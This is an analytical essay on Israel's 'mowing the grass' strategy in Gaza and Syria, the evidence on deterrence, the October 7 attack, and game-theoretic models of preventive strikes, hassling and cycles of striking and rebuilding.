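### The dead, and the metaphor

The four operations killed about 4,100 Palestinians and 105 people on the Israeli side, a ratio of roughly 39 to one. A UN commission of inquiry counted 1,462 civilians among the Palestinians killed in 2014. Reiff, writing during the Gaza border protests of 2018, explains the imbalance with an argument by Yagil Levy, an Israeli scholar of the military. Levy holds that when a public accepts the use of force but not the loss of soldiers, its army protects the soldiers with more firepower, which kills more civilians on the other side. By Levy's count, for each soldier it lost, Israel killed six Palestinian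 civilians in the uprising that began in 1987 and 86 in Cast Lead.

The metaphor of "mowing the grass" hides these deaths. Mowing is a chore that harms no bystanders and needs no justification, so describing a bombing campaign this way treats the people it kills as part of routine maintenance. Inbar and Shamir could answer that the grass stands for weapons, and that Hamas chose to keep its weapons among civilians. That affects who is to blame for the deaths but does not make them minor, and anyone who plans to repeat these operations has to count the deaths every time.

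In an op-ed reprinted by the Press Herald, RAND strategist Cohen (2023) also objects on practical grounds. He argues that each round brings a few years of relative peace at best and radicalizes the people who live through it, so the attacker strengthens the motive to rebuild while destroying the means. Cohen proposes instead giving Gazans economic prospects and political alternatives to Hamas, even if that means loosening the blockade. He concedes that this would be costly and hard for the Israeli public to accept.

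### Measuring deterrence attack by attack

Berman, Khadka and colleagues (*Deterrence Through Response Curves*, 2024) tested whether the operations had reduced the violence. They used daily UN security reports that give the time of each attack to within five minutes. From June 2007 to December 2017 they found 1,168 episodes of fighting, counting an episode as over once 48 hours had passed without an attack. Half of the episodes lasted less than five hours, and the average lull lasted about eight days. To compare an airstrike with a mortar round, they scored each type of weapon by the casualties it tended to cause, counting five injuries as one death.

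A response curve gives the damage one side inflicts, on average, after suffering a given amount. Let G be the damage to Gaza and I the damage to Israel in a single action. In the study's simplest estimates, the curves at low levels of violence are roughly

G = 0.11 + 5.4 × I

I = 0.010 + 0.028 × G

The product of the slopes is about 0.15, so fighting does not spiral: after each side has replied once, about 15% of an unusual surge in violence remains. The constants mean that each side inflicts some damage even when it has suffered none, so the fighting never stops altogether. In the fuller estimates, the curves cross at about 0.15 for Gaza and 0.015 for Israel, and exchanges tend to return to that level. Berman and colleagues call this incomplete deterrence.

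They excluded the period's three large operations from the estimates and compared the curves before and after each. The Gazan curve moved toward less violence all three times, and the shift was statistically significant for 2012 and 2014. The Israeli curve did not move significantly. They cite Gibilisco's 2023 model, which also uses data from Gaza, and note that a government could rationally launch an operation whose effect wears off, provided the calmer period lasts long enough.

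Israel launched its operations when rocket fire was unusually heavy, so it would probably have declined somewhat anyway. The UN reports are incomplete. They record 3,522 Gazan deaths from 2007 to 2018, fewer than other counts for the three operations alone.

The finding on missile defense is even less certain. In the April 2024 draft, Iron Dome had not shifted the Gazan curve at all, which surprised the researchers. In the version that Berman and colleagues issued through the National Bureau of Economic Research later that year, missile defense did shift the curve toward less violence, and the abstract no longer mentioned the operations.

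The broader result, that exchanges die down quickly, has more support. *Mostly Deterred* (Abrahams, Berman and colleagues, 2019) had used similar data from 2007 to 2014 and found little sign that retaliation keeps the conflict going. Earlier research by others found that Israeli attacks led to escalation, but Berman and colleagues suspect that its statistical method exaggerated how long each side kept responding.

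The main weakness of this evidence as a test of the doctrine is that it measures attacks, while Inbar and Shamir cared first about capability. A fall in attacks could equally mean that Hamas had been weakened or that it was saving its strength.

### The campaign between the wars

Syria is a better example for supporters of repeated strikes. From about 2013, Israeli aircraft attacked Iranian weapons on their way to Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran arms, and later the bases Iran was setting up in Syria. Israelis call this the campaign between the wars. Reiff treats such raids, along with the assassination of weapons experts, as part of mowing the grass. Israeli officials said in 2018 that they had hit more than 200 Iranian targets in Syria over two years, or about two a week. Israel seldom acknowledged individual raids, which made it easier for Syria and Iran not to respond.

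Conditions in Syria favored the attacker far more than in Gaza. A convoy is exposed while it moves and usually has few civilians around it, and any replacement must make the same long journey. Syria's government was also busy with a civil war. Each raid gained little time, but the raids were easy enough for Israel to continue them for years.

Iran did not build the large force on Israel's northern border that Israeli planners had feared. It is unclear how much the raids contributed, because Russia, which also had forces in Syria, had its own reasons for limiting Iran. The campaign worked best against an enemy still too weak to hit back, and it did less to contain Hezbollah, which by 2023 had well over 100,000 rockets and missiles by most estimates. Inbar admits in an essay for the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS) that this arsenal deterred Israel from acting in Lebanon.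 Israel therefore bombed weapons freely in Syria but mostly left them alone once they reached Lebanon.

### October 7, 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 200 hostages. Israel gave up on containing Hamas and set out to destroy its army and its government. In just over a month, more than 12,000 people died in Gaza, at least 5,000 of them children, according to the Crisis Group. That was nearly three times the toll of the four earlier operations combined.

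Two weeks after the attack, Shamir (2023) wrote in *The End of Mowing the Grass* that Israeli deterrence had "completely collapsed" and that limited rounds of fighting were no longer enough. He called ending Hamas rule a matter of survival, though he and Inbar had called it unattainable in 2014, and he still doubted that anyone could eradicate the movement itself. He did not return to the question of who would govern Gaza instead, which had been a main reason for the earlier, limited aim.

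Critics of the doctrine say that Hamas learned from each round of fighting. Hammes, who had warned against the strategy in 2014, writes in *Rewind and Reconnoiter* (2023) that Hamas dug tunnels when Israel strengthened its surface defenses, and fired more rockets when Israel went after the tunnels. When Iron Dome stopped the rockets, Hamas spent years preparing an attack that would defeat both Iron Dome and the new border wall. Israel's operations had mostly destroyed things it could count, such as launchers, workshops and tunnels. The October 7 assault depended above all on several thousand trained men crossing a fence, a capability that costs little and is hard to see from the air.

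Lieberman (2025) argues in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?* that Hamas was never deterred. Hamas wanted a long war of attrition and could present each defeat as a temporary setback, so limited punishment gave it the war it wanted. Lieberman also argues that Iron Dome made the problem worse by making each round of fighting bearable for Israelis, who then saw less need for a more demanding response. Lieberman recommends a ground war that defeats the enemy's strategy, followed by a prompt withdrawal, and cites the 2006 war in Lebanon, after which the border was largely quiet for 17 years.

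The Lebanese example partly undercuts Lieberman's theory, because Hezbollah built up its enormous arsenal during those 17 years. He also wrongly says that Israel used no ground troops in 2014, but correcting this helps his theory a little, since the longest interval between operations came after the 2014 ground war.

Inbar's defense is that Israel did too little. Israel "did not 'mow the grass' short enough", he writes in the JISS essay, and it launched large operations only after long periods of rocket fire. Between operations, it offered Hamas quiet in return for quiet and let Qatar send money, which gave Hamas time to build. This argument is more than hindsight, because Inbar and Bacharach (2024) had drafted their criticism of Israeli restraint, in *The Perils of Containment\Restraint in Israel's National Security Behavior*, before the attack. But restraint before each large operation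 was also part of the strategy as Inbar and Shamir described it, so Inbar is partly arguing against his own earlier account.

Inbar's point shows that Israel launched its large operations in response to rocket fire, not when Hamas reached a fixed level of capability. In practice the strike threshold was a level of provocation, and Hamas could stay below it by holding its fire. It did so in August 2022 and May 2023, when Israel fought Islamic Jihad in Gaza, and many Israeli officials took this restraint as proof of deterrence. Berman and colleagues date the preparations for the attack to about 2021 and note that an enemy can hide a change in its calculations until it strikes. Strictly speaking, then, Israel never had a standing strike policy in Gaza. Shelah (2026) points out in *The New Security Strategy* that Israel has never had a written, approved and public security strategy.

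A policy with a true capability threshold might have led Israel to attack sooner. It would also have meant more operations and more dead civilians, and Israel would have had to recognize infantry training as the danger that mattered. Kuperwasser, a retired Israeli intelligence general, called mowing the grass the "lesser evil" while admitting that it let Hamas grow stronger, and a stricter policy would have made that evil considerably greater.

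Others blame intelligence failures rather than the doctrine. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' political worldviews affect which warnings they accept, and that overconfidence in technology is a common cause of surprise. Haass (2024) points to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who allowed Hamas economic support for a decade to keep the Palestinians divided, and to the army, which had most of its battalions in the West Bank and left the Gaza border nearly unprotected. Gat (2024), in *Caution, The New Concept*, also describes a mood of overconfidence and complacency.

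A better-guarded border would have made the attack far less deadly, but these failures do not excuse the doctrine. An attacker that lets its enemy rebuild has to watch the rebuilding closely and believe what it sees, even through years when little happens. Each quiet year after 2014 seemed to confirm that Hamas was deterred, and gave Israel less reason to watch closely.

Many Israeli strategists concluded that Israel should strike earlier and more often. Another JISS paper calls for a return to the preventive use of force. After Israel killed Hezbollah's military commander in Beirut in late 2025, the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said, "We will not allow threats to develop," The Jerusalem Post reported. By then Israel had also bombed Iran, which Inbar and Shamir had said needed separate treatment.

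## Models of strikes short of war, 2014 to 2022

Between 2014 and 2022, a few political scientists used game theory to work out how a target behaves when it expects a strike. They specified who moves when, what each side knows and what each outcome is worth to it. Then they looked for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In Fearon's and Powell's earlier models of the commitment problem, the declining state chose between a bargain and a decisive war, and its rival's growing strength was taken as given. In the later models, the target decides whether to build up its strength, and in some of them the attacker can respond with limited force.

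### Arming in the open and arming in secret

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model a target that chooses whether to invest in a weapon, which takes time to develop. The attacker gets some information about that choice, possibly incomplete, and then decides whether to start a preventive war before the weapon is ready.

If the attacker sees every investment, there is no war, because the target never starts on a weapon that the attacker would fight to stop, and the attacker tolerates any weapon that would harm it less than a war would.

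A target that can hide its work may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is complete. The attacker knows this, so a lack of evidence does not reassure it. If the target never armed, the attacker would have no reason to strike without proof, and the target could then safely arm in secret. But if the target always armed, the attacker would always strike, and the money spent on arming would be wasted. In equilibrium, therefore, the target arms some of the time, and the attacker sometimes strikes without proof.

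A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how often attacks hit states that have no program. Suppose an attack does the attacker 10 units of harm and always destroys any existing program, while a finished weapon would do the attacker 50. Attacking without proof is then worthwhile only if the chance that the target is arming is at least 10/50, or 20%. If the chance were higher, the attacker would always strike and the target would stop arming; if it were lower, the attacker would never strike and the target would arm freely. The chance therefore settles at 20%, and four out of five attacks made without proof hit a state that has no program. If the harm from attacking falls to 5, the chance settles at 10% and nine out of ten such attacks are mistaken.

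More reliable attacks are also more often mistaken. An attack that worked only half the time would justify its cost of 10 only if there were at least a 40% chance that the target was arming, so three in five such attacks would be mistaken, compared with four in five for an attack that always works. Low-cost, reliable attacks deter well, so fewer states arm, and states attacked on suspicion are more likely to be innocent.

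Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the US invasion of Iraq in 2003, which fits because the United States attacked a much weaker state on ambiguous evidence when that state had no active nuclear program. In the model, inspectors also have value beyond what they destroy, because an attacker that spends money on better information makes fewer blind attacks. Spending it on better aircraft instead raises the share of blind attacks made in error.

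### How limited force can avert a war

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the attacker can only go to war or hold back. Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, studied the options in between, which he named hassling. Hassling is limited force that blunts a rising state's growth so that the two sides can keep bargaining. Examples include Israel's 2007 raid on Syria's reactor and American support for the Afghan rebels who fought the Soviet Union.

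Schram (2021) argues in *Hassling* that such operations can prevent a war, although policymakers and scholars often regard them as dangerous because a misstep can start one. Under Powell's condition, if a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the two sides can reach a bargain they both prefer to war only if the rival's gain is no more than 25 percentage points. If the rival is about to gain 30 points and cannot commit to stopping at 20, a limited campaign that holds the gain to 20 makes such a bargain possible again. If the campaign destroys less than a fifth of the prize, it also leaves the two sides more to divide than a war would. Even the target can be better off than it would be in a war, despite the damage from the raids.

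Hassling harms both sides, so both would do better still with the same bargain and no raids. But hassling also weakens the target in any later war, so an attacker that stops can expect the target to grow stronger and demand more. For this reason, Schram (2017) found in *Essays on counterinsurgency and grey zone conflict* that there may be no peaceful equilibrium that both would prefer.

The 2021 article examines the raid on Syria, American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russia's operations in Ukraine from 2014. The last two ended in larger wars, with the United States invading Iraq in 2003 and Russia launching a full invasion of Ukraine the year after the article appeared. These outcomes do not contradict the model, since Schram claims only that hassling can avert a war, and twelve years without an invasion of Iraq may count as a partial success. But the attacker fared best in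 Syria, where the target did not rebuild.

In Liu's *Hassling as Money Burning* (2021), limited conflict instead keeps the peace by reducing what a declining state would gain from winning a preventive war. It does not slow the power shift. The two states share a source of low-level violence, such as a guerrilla conflict, that they can end only together. Because this violence would outlast a victory by either state, a declining state that won a preventive war would still have to live with it.

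Lingering violence can greatly reduce the payment needed for peace. Suppose the declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now and a 40% chance later, each period counts for 80% as much as the one before, and the relevant costs of war equal a fifth of one period's prize. To accept peace, the declining state would need a first payment of 1.2 times that period's prize, which is more than its rival has. If lingering violence would ruin a fifth of whatever a victor holds, the necessary payment falls to 0.6 times the prize, which the rival can make. Liu predicts that the two sides will end the violence once the power shift is over, because both then have good reason to do so.

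Liu's account fits a border militia better than an air campaign, which the attacker can stop whenever it likes. The prediction that hassling ends also depends on the power shift happening only once. If the target starts rising again after each strike, the reason to continue the violence remains.

Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, a 2025 conference paper, add that limited force can help states trust each other. In their model, only the rising state knows whether its aims are hostile. Because its rival can answer a small provocation with a small response, the rival never needs to go to war, and a rising state with modest aims can prove them by holding back. Schram and Yoder conclude that mistaken preventive wars should be rarer than many scholars believe. However, restraint reassures a rival only if the rival can see it, and the mistakes in Debs and Monteiro's model come from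 what the attacker cannot see.

### A target that does not know its rival

So far, an attacker that gets better at hassling seems only to gain. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, shows that it can end up worse off. A curriculum vitae by Schram (2024) lists the published version as *When Capabilities Backfire*, in The Journal of Politics for 2022. In the 2020 draft, two states divide a prize worth 1, and they move in this order:

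1. Chance makes the attacker either strong or weak at hassling. The attacker knows which it is, but the target knows only the odds.
2. The target chooses how much new strength, t, to build, and the attacker sees the choice.
3. The attacker either goes to war before the new strength is ready or hassles by an amount h, which can be zero.
4. If there is no war, the attacker offers the target a share of the prize.
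5. The target accepts or fights. Its chance of winning is now its original chance plus t minus h.

In Schram's model, the target builds openly but cannot tell how much the attacker will tolerate, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's the attacker cannot tell what the target is building.

Rivals can judge part of the attacker's skill at hassling from its past raids and announced weapons, while the rest is private. In 2007 Syria knew Israel's record of raids, but it probably did not know that Israel could disable its air defenses with a cyberattack, or whether Israel would be willing to do so.

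Call the total skill F. Hassling by h costs the attacker h²/F, so a given amount of damage is cheaper for a skilled attacker. If it hassles at all, its best choice is h = F/2. It prefers hassling to war as long as

t ≤ w + F/4

where w is the two sides' combined cost of war. A skilled attacker will therefore tolerate a larger buildup before it goes to war, because it has a cheaper way of dealing with the buildup.

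In the basic version, the target gives up nothing by building, so it wants to build right up to the attacker's limit, but it has to guess where that limit is. If it stops at the weak attacker's limit, there is never a war. If it builds up to the strong attacker's limit, it gets a better bargain from a strong attacker, but a weak one goes to war.

When the target plays safe, a strong attacker benefits because the target can't rule out that the attacker is weak. The target builds less than a strong attacker would have tolerated, which raises the strong attacker's payoff by (F_strong − F_weak)/4. A weak attacker does not gain in this way, because the target always builds enough that hassling is no better than war for a weak attacker.

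Schram then raises the public part of the attacker's skill and calls the result a deterrence failure if neither type of attacker gains and at least one loses. In this model, that can happen only if the attacker becomes more predictable or the target becomes bolder.

### When the attacker becomes easier to predict

In Schram's example of predictability, the attacker is equally likely to be weak or strong. The two types start with skill levels of 0.5 and 1.0, and a public improvement raises these to 0.8 and 1.1, which makes both types better at hassling but also more alike. The target can then safely raise its buildup from 0.625 to 0.70. No war occurs before or after the change. The weak attacker's payoff stays at 0.40, but the strong attacker's falls from 0.525 to 0.475 because the target no longer has to allow as much for the possibility that it faces a weak one.

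Schram applies this to the Cold War, when the two superpowers avoided nuclear war but fought each other through smaller conflicts. Scholars call this pattern the stability-instability paradox and usually explain it by the balance of nuclear forces. Schram adds that both sides had become good at covert operations. The Soviet Union could invade Afghanistan in 1979 expecting the United States to arm rebels rather than put nuclear forces on alert. Schram's explanation seems plausible, but it is hard to separate from the usual one, because fear of nuclear war also gave both governments a reason to develop covert methods.

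### When the target becomes bolder

The other effect can turn a peaceful rivalry into a violent one. The target risks war when

p_strong × (F_strong − F_weak)/4 > p_weak × (w − F_weak/4)

where p_strong and p_weak are the chances of facing each type of attacker. The left side is what the target expects to gain by building more against a strong attacker, and the right side is what it expects to lose by provoking a weak one.

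In Schram's example, the target starts with an even chance of winning a war. War would reduce the target's payoff by 0.4 and the attacker's by 0.1, so w is 0.5. The attacker has an 80% chance of being strong. A public improvement raises a weak attacker's skill from 0.5 to 0.6 and a strong attacker's from 0.7 to 1.3.

Before the improvement, the gamble would gain the target 0.04 on average and lose it 0.075, so the target plays safe. Afterward the gain is 0.14 and the loss 0.07, so it gambles. The results follow from Schram's formulas:

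| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Strength the target builds | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Weak attacker's response | Hassles | Goes to war |
| Strong attacker's response | Hassles by 0.35 | Hassles by 0.65 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20% |
| Weak attacker's payoff | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Strong attacker's payoff | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Target's expected payoff | 0.395 | 0.24 |

The target also loses, but it would do worse by staying cautious, which would now give it a payoff of only 0.17. It cannot recover its old payoff, because the attacker has its new skill whatever the target does.

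The strong attacker's campaign is more effective by the usual military measure. It removes nearly twice as much of the target's new strength and leaves the target with a 67.5% chance of winning a later war, instead of 77.5%. But hassling on this scale reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.325 instead of 0.175, and this extra loss is larger than the benefit. A government that judged the improvement by damage to the target's program would mistakenly think it had succeeded.

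The result depends heavily on which attacker improves. If the weak attacker had caught up instead, the gap between the two limits would have narrowed and the gamble would have become less attractive. Schram also finds that an attacker never loses from skill that it keeps secret. However, a secret capability may leak, and using it can reveal it. Schram further finds that better hassling cannot cause deterrence to fail if it also makes the attacker better at full war, which suggests that an attacker should avoid buying tools that are useful only for raids.

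Schram also allows that an attacker able to reliably wreck a program at almost no cost might persuade its rivals not to pay for one, which is what supporters of a standing strike policy hope for. Schram doubts that this is easy to achieve, since a determined state may accept huge costs or find ways to protect its program.

### Saddam Hussein after Desert Fox

Schram's main historical case for the emboldening effect is Iraq between Operation Desert Fox, the four days of bombing in December 1998, and the invasion of 2003. Saddam kept inspectors out even though he had no nuclear program to hide and knew from 1991 that his army could not resist the United States. Schram argues that Desert Fox led him to expect that defiance would bring more air strikes, which he could survive, and that he might have avoided the risk if war had seemed the likelier response.

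In this reading, Iraq's refusal of inspections corresponds to the buildup in the model. Everyone could see the refusal, and it strengthened Iraq by hiding the size and location of its forces from enemies who might have used the information.

Part of the evidence is what Saddam told George Piro, an FBI agent, after his capture. Saddam said that he had kept inspectors out mainly because of Iran. He worried more about Iran learning of Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation, and said that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike. Schram also cites recorded conversations from before the war. In one, an adviser told Saddam that the Americans would use air strikes instead of troops in any new incident because of their experience in Somalia.

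These statements make it credible that Saddam expected bombing rather than invasion, but they are weaker evidence that Desert Fox gave him the idea. The adviser cited both recent air strikes and Somalia, where American troops had suffered losses in 1993. Saddam had also begun his campaign against the inspectors in October 1997, more than a year before Desert Fox, and by then he had faced American air patrols and occasional missile strikes for years. At most, the operation confirmed a belief he already held and encouraged him to keep inspectors out afterward.

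Saddam's remark about Iran creates another difficulty, because if he feared exposure to Iran more than American retaliation, a greater threat of war might not have moved him. But later events support Schram. The bombing had not got inspectors back into Iraq, but the threat of war did in November 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade. That threat came too late to convince Washington that Iraq had nothing to hide.

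The model fits the American side less well. In the model, the attacker goes to war because it was always the type that found hassling unattractive, and the target was unlucky to face it. But the United States was very good at hassling in 2003, as it had been in 1998. It had become less willing to live with uncertainty about Iraq, above all after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and under a different president. Schram counts willingness as part of private skill, which makes the case fit better, but in the model the attacker's type is fixed before the target moves. Saddam may have judged the Clinton administration correctly but wrongly assumed that its successor would behave the same way.

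Schram acknowledges that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at precision bombing. Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the same war needs fewer assumptions about Saddam's thinking because it depends on what Washington could not rule out. The two explanations are compatible. Together they describe a trap in which Saddam kept his secrets because he expected only bombing, and the United States invaded partly because of those secrets.

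### What happens when the target starts again

Schram's 2020 model ends after one buildup, one response and one bargain. In Liu's model, the balance of power shifts once and then doesn't change again. Neither model has a target that loses part of its program, rebuilds it and faces the same attacker again, so neither has a delay or a strike threshold.

This matters most for the claim that an attacker loses less by hassling than by going to war. That may well be true of a single campaign, but it may not be true of a long series, especially for a patient government. In Schram's 2021 argument, the peace that limited force secures also depends on keeping the target's rise small. If the target recovers after each strike, the attacker must keep striking to preserve the bargain.

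Repetition should also change what each side knows, because every strike shows the target more of what the attacker can and will do. Schram notes that if the target knew the attacker's skill exactly, it would always build right up to the limit, and the attacker would do no better than by going to war. If that carries over to repeated rounds, a standing strike policy would slowly erode the advantage a strong attacker gets from the target's uncertainty. It would also remove the target's reason to gamble, so there might be fewer wars while the hassling continued. New weapons and new leaders would restore some of the uncertainty.

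The target also does not learn in the 2020 model. Hassling works according to a fixed formula, so the target cannot bury its equipment or train spare engineers after the first raid. The model also excludes the risk that a limited strike grows into a war by accident. Schram left that risk out deliberately, to show that better hassling can lead to war without it, but an attacker planning its tenth strike would have to include it.

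Finally, building is free in the basic version, so the target always builds. A real target that has lost an expensive plant has to decide whether to pay for another one that the attacker may also destroy. That decision depends on how long it expects to keep the new plant and what it could gain in the meantime.

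## A model of striking and rebuilding, 2023

In July 2023, three months before the October 7 attack, Gibilisco, of the California Institute of Technology, published a model in which the target can rebuild after every strike and the attacker can strike again each time. It addresses why armed groups kept building weapons and governments kept attacking them, both in Gaza and in American operations in Africa and Asia. A group that expects a government to destroy its rockets seems to waste money by building them, and a government that expects the group to rebuild at once seems to waste money by attacking.

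Earlier research had dealt with part of the problem. Keohane and Zeckhauser, in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, compared a group's capacity for violence to a stock of pollution, and advised governments to combine steady abatement with a periodic cleanup. But an armed group, unlike a polluted lake, may change its behavior because it expects a cleanup. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for this kind of mistake, treating a rational opponent like the weather. The mowing metaphor can lead to the same mistake. *Terrorists’ Eradication Versus Perpetual Terror War* (2013) came closer to Gibilisco's approach. It modeled a government and an armed group that both make choices in a game without end, and gave conditions under which a strike destroys the group's resources completely.

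### Three assumptions and three equilibria

Gibilisco takes three assumptions from the metaphor. The attacker sees any rebuilding before deciding whether to strike. Capability lasts until the attacker destroys it, at some loss to itself. The game has no last round, so the target always has another chance to rebuild.

Both sides also know each other's costs. Gibilisco's model does not include the uncertainty that Schram's 2020 model and Debs and Monteiro's model depend on, but it still produces cycles of attack and recovery, without assuming that either side wants revenge or plans to punish the other. The assumption of good information is reasonable for Gaza because, as Berman and colleagues point out, opponents in such a long conflict have had many chances to learn about each other.

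If the costs of striking and rebuilding are high enough that neither side would pay them in every period, each side's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. The attacker strikes only if it expects the target to stay down for a while, and the target rebuilds only if it expects the attacker to hold off for a while. The same costs can then support three different equilibria:

- **Deterrence.** The attacker would strike any capable target, so the target never rebuilds.
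- **Unchecked capability.** The target always rebuilds, so the attacker never bothers to strike. Gibilisco calls this rampant terrorism.
- **Cycles.** The target rebuilds some of the time and the attacker strikes some of the time, and neither can predict exactly when the other will act.

The attacker has a standing strike policy only in the deterrence equilibrium, where it never has to carry the policy out, except perhaps once at the start. In the cycles, the target rebuilds because it correctly believes that the attacker will sometimes let it keep what it has built. A long history of strikes is therefore poor evidence of a standing strike policy, because a target that believed in one would have built little for the attacker to strike.

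### A version with two levels

The following version simplifies Gibilisco's model by giving the target only two levels of capability, weak and capable. All the numbers are invented. Each period has three steps:

1. A weak target decides whether to pay k to become capable.
2. The attacker sees the result. If the target is capable, the attacker can pay c to strike, which makes the target weak again.
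3. If the target is still capable, it gains b and the attacker suffers h.

Each period starts where the last one ended. Both sides discount the future by a factor δ, so with δ = 0.9, a loss of 10 in the next period counts as 9 in the current one.

All three equilibria exist if

c(1 − δ) < h < c and k(1 − δ) < b

The condition h < c means a strike is worse for the attacker than a single period of harm, so the attacker loses by striking a target that rebuilds immediately. If h were larger than c, the attacker would strike every time and only deterrence would remain. The condition c(1 − δ) < h means a strike is better for the attacker than suffering the harm forever. If this condition fails, the attacker never strikes. The last condition means a target that expects never to be attacked is better off rebuilding.

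In the cycles, each side must be indifferent between its two choices, because otherwise it would take the better one every time. Let x be the chance that the attacker leaves a capable target alone in a given period, and y the chance that a weak target rebuilds.

If the target is indifferent, it can do no better than stay weak for ever, so being weak is worth zero to it. Being capable must then be worth exactly the price of getting there, which is k. With chance x the target keeps its program, gains b, and starts the next period still capable, which is worth δk today. Otherwise it is weak again and has nothing. So

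k = x(b + δk), which gives x = k/(b + δk)

For the attacker, compare striking now with waiting one period and striking then. Striking now costs c, and if the target rebuilds, which happens with chance y, the attacker has to strike again next period. Waiting costs h now and a strike next period. Either way the target is weak at the end of the next period, so everything after that is the same. Indifference requires

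c + δyc = h + δc, which gives y = (h − c(1 − δ))/(δc)

When δ = 0.9, b = 1, h = 2, c = 4 and k = 2, the attacker strikes a capable target 29% of the time, and a weak target rebuilds 44% of the time. After a strike, the target takes 2.25 periods on average to rebuild, then keeps its program for 2.5 periods on average before the next strike. It is therefore capable at the end of 53% of periods (2.5 out of every 4.75).

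The attacker gains nothing from the cycles. When it faces a capable target, it expects future losses with a present value of 20, the same as if it never struck. This is because striking and holding back are equally good for it each time, so always holding back would do just as well. In the deterrence equilibrium, the attacker loses 4 from one strike and nothing afterward. A weak target gains nothing from the cycles either, because over time the cost of rebuilding cancels out the benefits.

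### Why costlier rebuilding can mean more capability

Gibilisco finds that in the cycling equilibrium, raising the cost of rebuilding, for example through sanctions or a blockade, leads to a stronger target rather than a weaker one. The two-level version of the model shows the size of the effect.

| Cost of rebuilding (k) | Chance of a strike on a capable target, per period | Average periods from one strike to the next | Share of periods the target ends capable |
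|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 4.75 | 53% |
| 4 | 13% | 8.9 | 75% |
| 8 | 2% | 42 | 95% |
| More than 10 | No strikes needed | None | 0% |

When a program costs more, the target will build it only if it expects to keep it longer. For the cycles to continue, the attacker must therefore strike less often. The chance that the target rebuilds doesn't change, because it depends only on the attacker's costs and discounting. The target rebuilds as quickly as before and then stays capable for longer.

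In this equilibrium, the delay is 2.25 periods whatever rebuilding costs. This contradicts supporters of mowing the grass, who argued that Israel could gain more time by destroying things that were expensive to replace. Their argument is stronger if expensive equipment also takes longer to make. The two-level version leaves out that possibility, since a target that pays for its program has it at once.

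The last row of the table shows that once k passes 10, the program isn't worth having even if the attacker never strikes, so the target gives up. Pressure just short of this point leaves the target capable nearly all the time, even though slightly more would end the program. Iraq after 1991 may have been past the equivalent point for nuclear weapons, since UN sanctions made any banned program extremely costly to Saddam.

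Tsebelis had described a similar effect using speeding as an example. Suppose drivers speed whenever they don't expect the police, and the police want to patrol only when enough drivers are speeding. A higher fine then leads to fewer patrols but the same amount of speeding. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, in which each side's incentives change only the other side's behavior. A speeding offense ends when the driver slows down, but Gibilisco's target keeps what it has built, so fewer strikes increase its capability rather than leaving it unchanged.

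People in laboratory experiments follow this logic only partly. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports an experiment at the University of Leipzig in which 196 people played a game where some could steal money and others could pay to inspect them. In theory, raising the penalty from 6 points to 25 should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. If governments and armed groups behave like these players, costlier rebuilding would reduce both strikes and rebuilding, and capability could rise or fall overall.

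A deeper problem is that a rise in k may not move the two sides from one row of the table to the next. Suppose k rises from 2 to 4 and the attacker goes on striking 29% of the time. Rebuilding now loses money, so the target stops. While the target stays down, the attacker has more reason to strike any capability that appears, which gives the target even less reason to rebuild. The two sides end up in the deterrence equilibrium. They would reach the second row only if the attacker cut its rate of strikes as soon as k rose, before the target changed its behavior.

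Speeding differs because when drivers slow down, the police patrol less, and speeding picks up again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) shows that large populations whose members copy their more successful neighbors cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely. In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycling, and high penalties then do suppress crime. In the game of strikes and rebuilding, nothing returns the players to the equilibrium once they move away from it. The attacker should always strike if the target rebuilds slightly less than 44% of the time, and never strike if it rebuilds slightly more often. The surprising effect of k holds for the cycling equilibrium, but it is risky to use it to forecast what a new sanction would do.

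### The calibration to Gaza and the peace-making dilemma

Gibilisco calibrated the full model to data on rockets fired from Gaza over time. This meant choosing values for the costs and benefits that made the model's behavior resemble the data, then changing one value at a time to see its effect.

Gibilisco calls the result a peace-making dilemma. Changing the government's incentives has comparatively little long-run effect on the conflict. Changing the group's incentives has more effect, but then either the group is highly capable more often or the government attacks more often.

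The two-level version reproduces the second half of the dilemma. Doubling k makes the program less attractive and leads to fewer strikes and more capability. Doubling b to 2 makes the program more attractive, which raises the chance of a strike to 47% and cuts the target's share of capable periods to 33%. Neither change reduces both strikes and capability. Cohen's proposal to give Gazans economic prospects and alternatives to Hamas would presumably lower b, so it would leave Hamas stronger and attacked less often while the cycles continued. Cohen could reply that the aim is to make rockets not worth having at all, which in the example requires b to fall below 0.2.

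The first half of the dilemma comes from the calibration, not from the logic of the game. In the two-level example, a 25% rise in the attacker's cost lowers the target's share of capable periods by about seven percentage points, and a 25% rise in the target's cost raises it by about seven. When the attacker's cost is higher, it will strike only if the target is likely to go longer without rebuilding, so the target has to rebuild less often. Raising the attacker's cost therefore leads to fewer strikes and less capability, the combination a peacemaker would want. Gibilisco finds the same direction of change in the full model, but the calibrated effect is small.

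The calibration estimates which costs would produce the data if the two sides were in the cycling equilibrium, but it does not test whether that equilibrium is the right description of Gaza. Rockets fired are also an imperfect measure of capability, since Hamas could build rockets without firing them.

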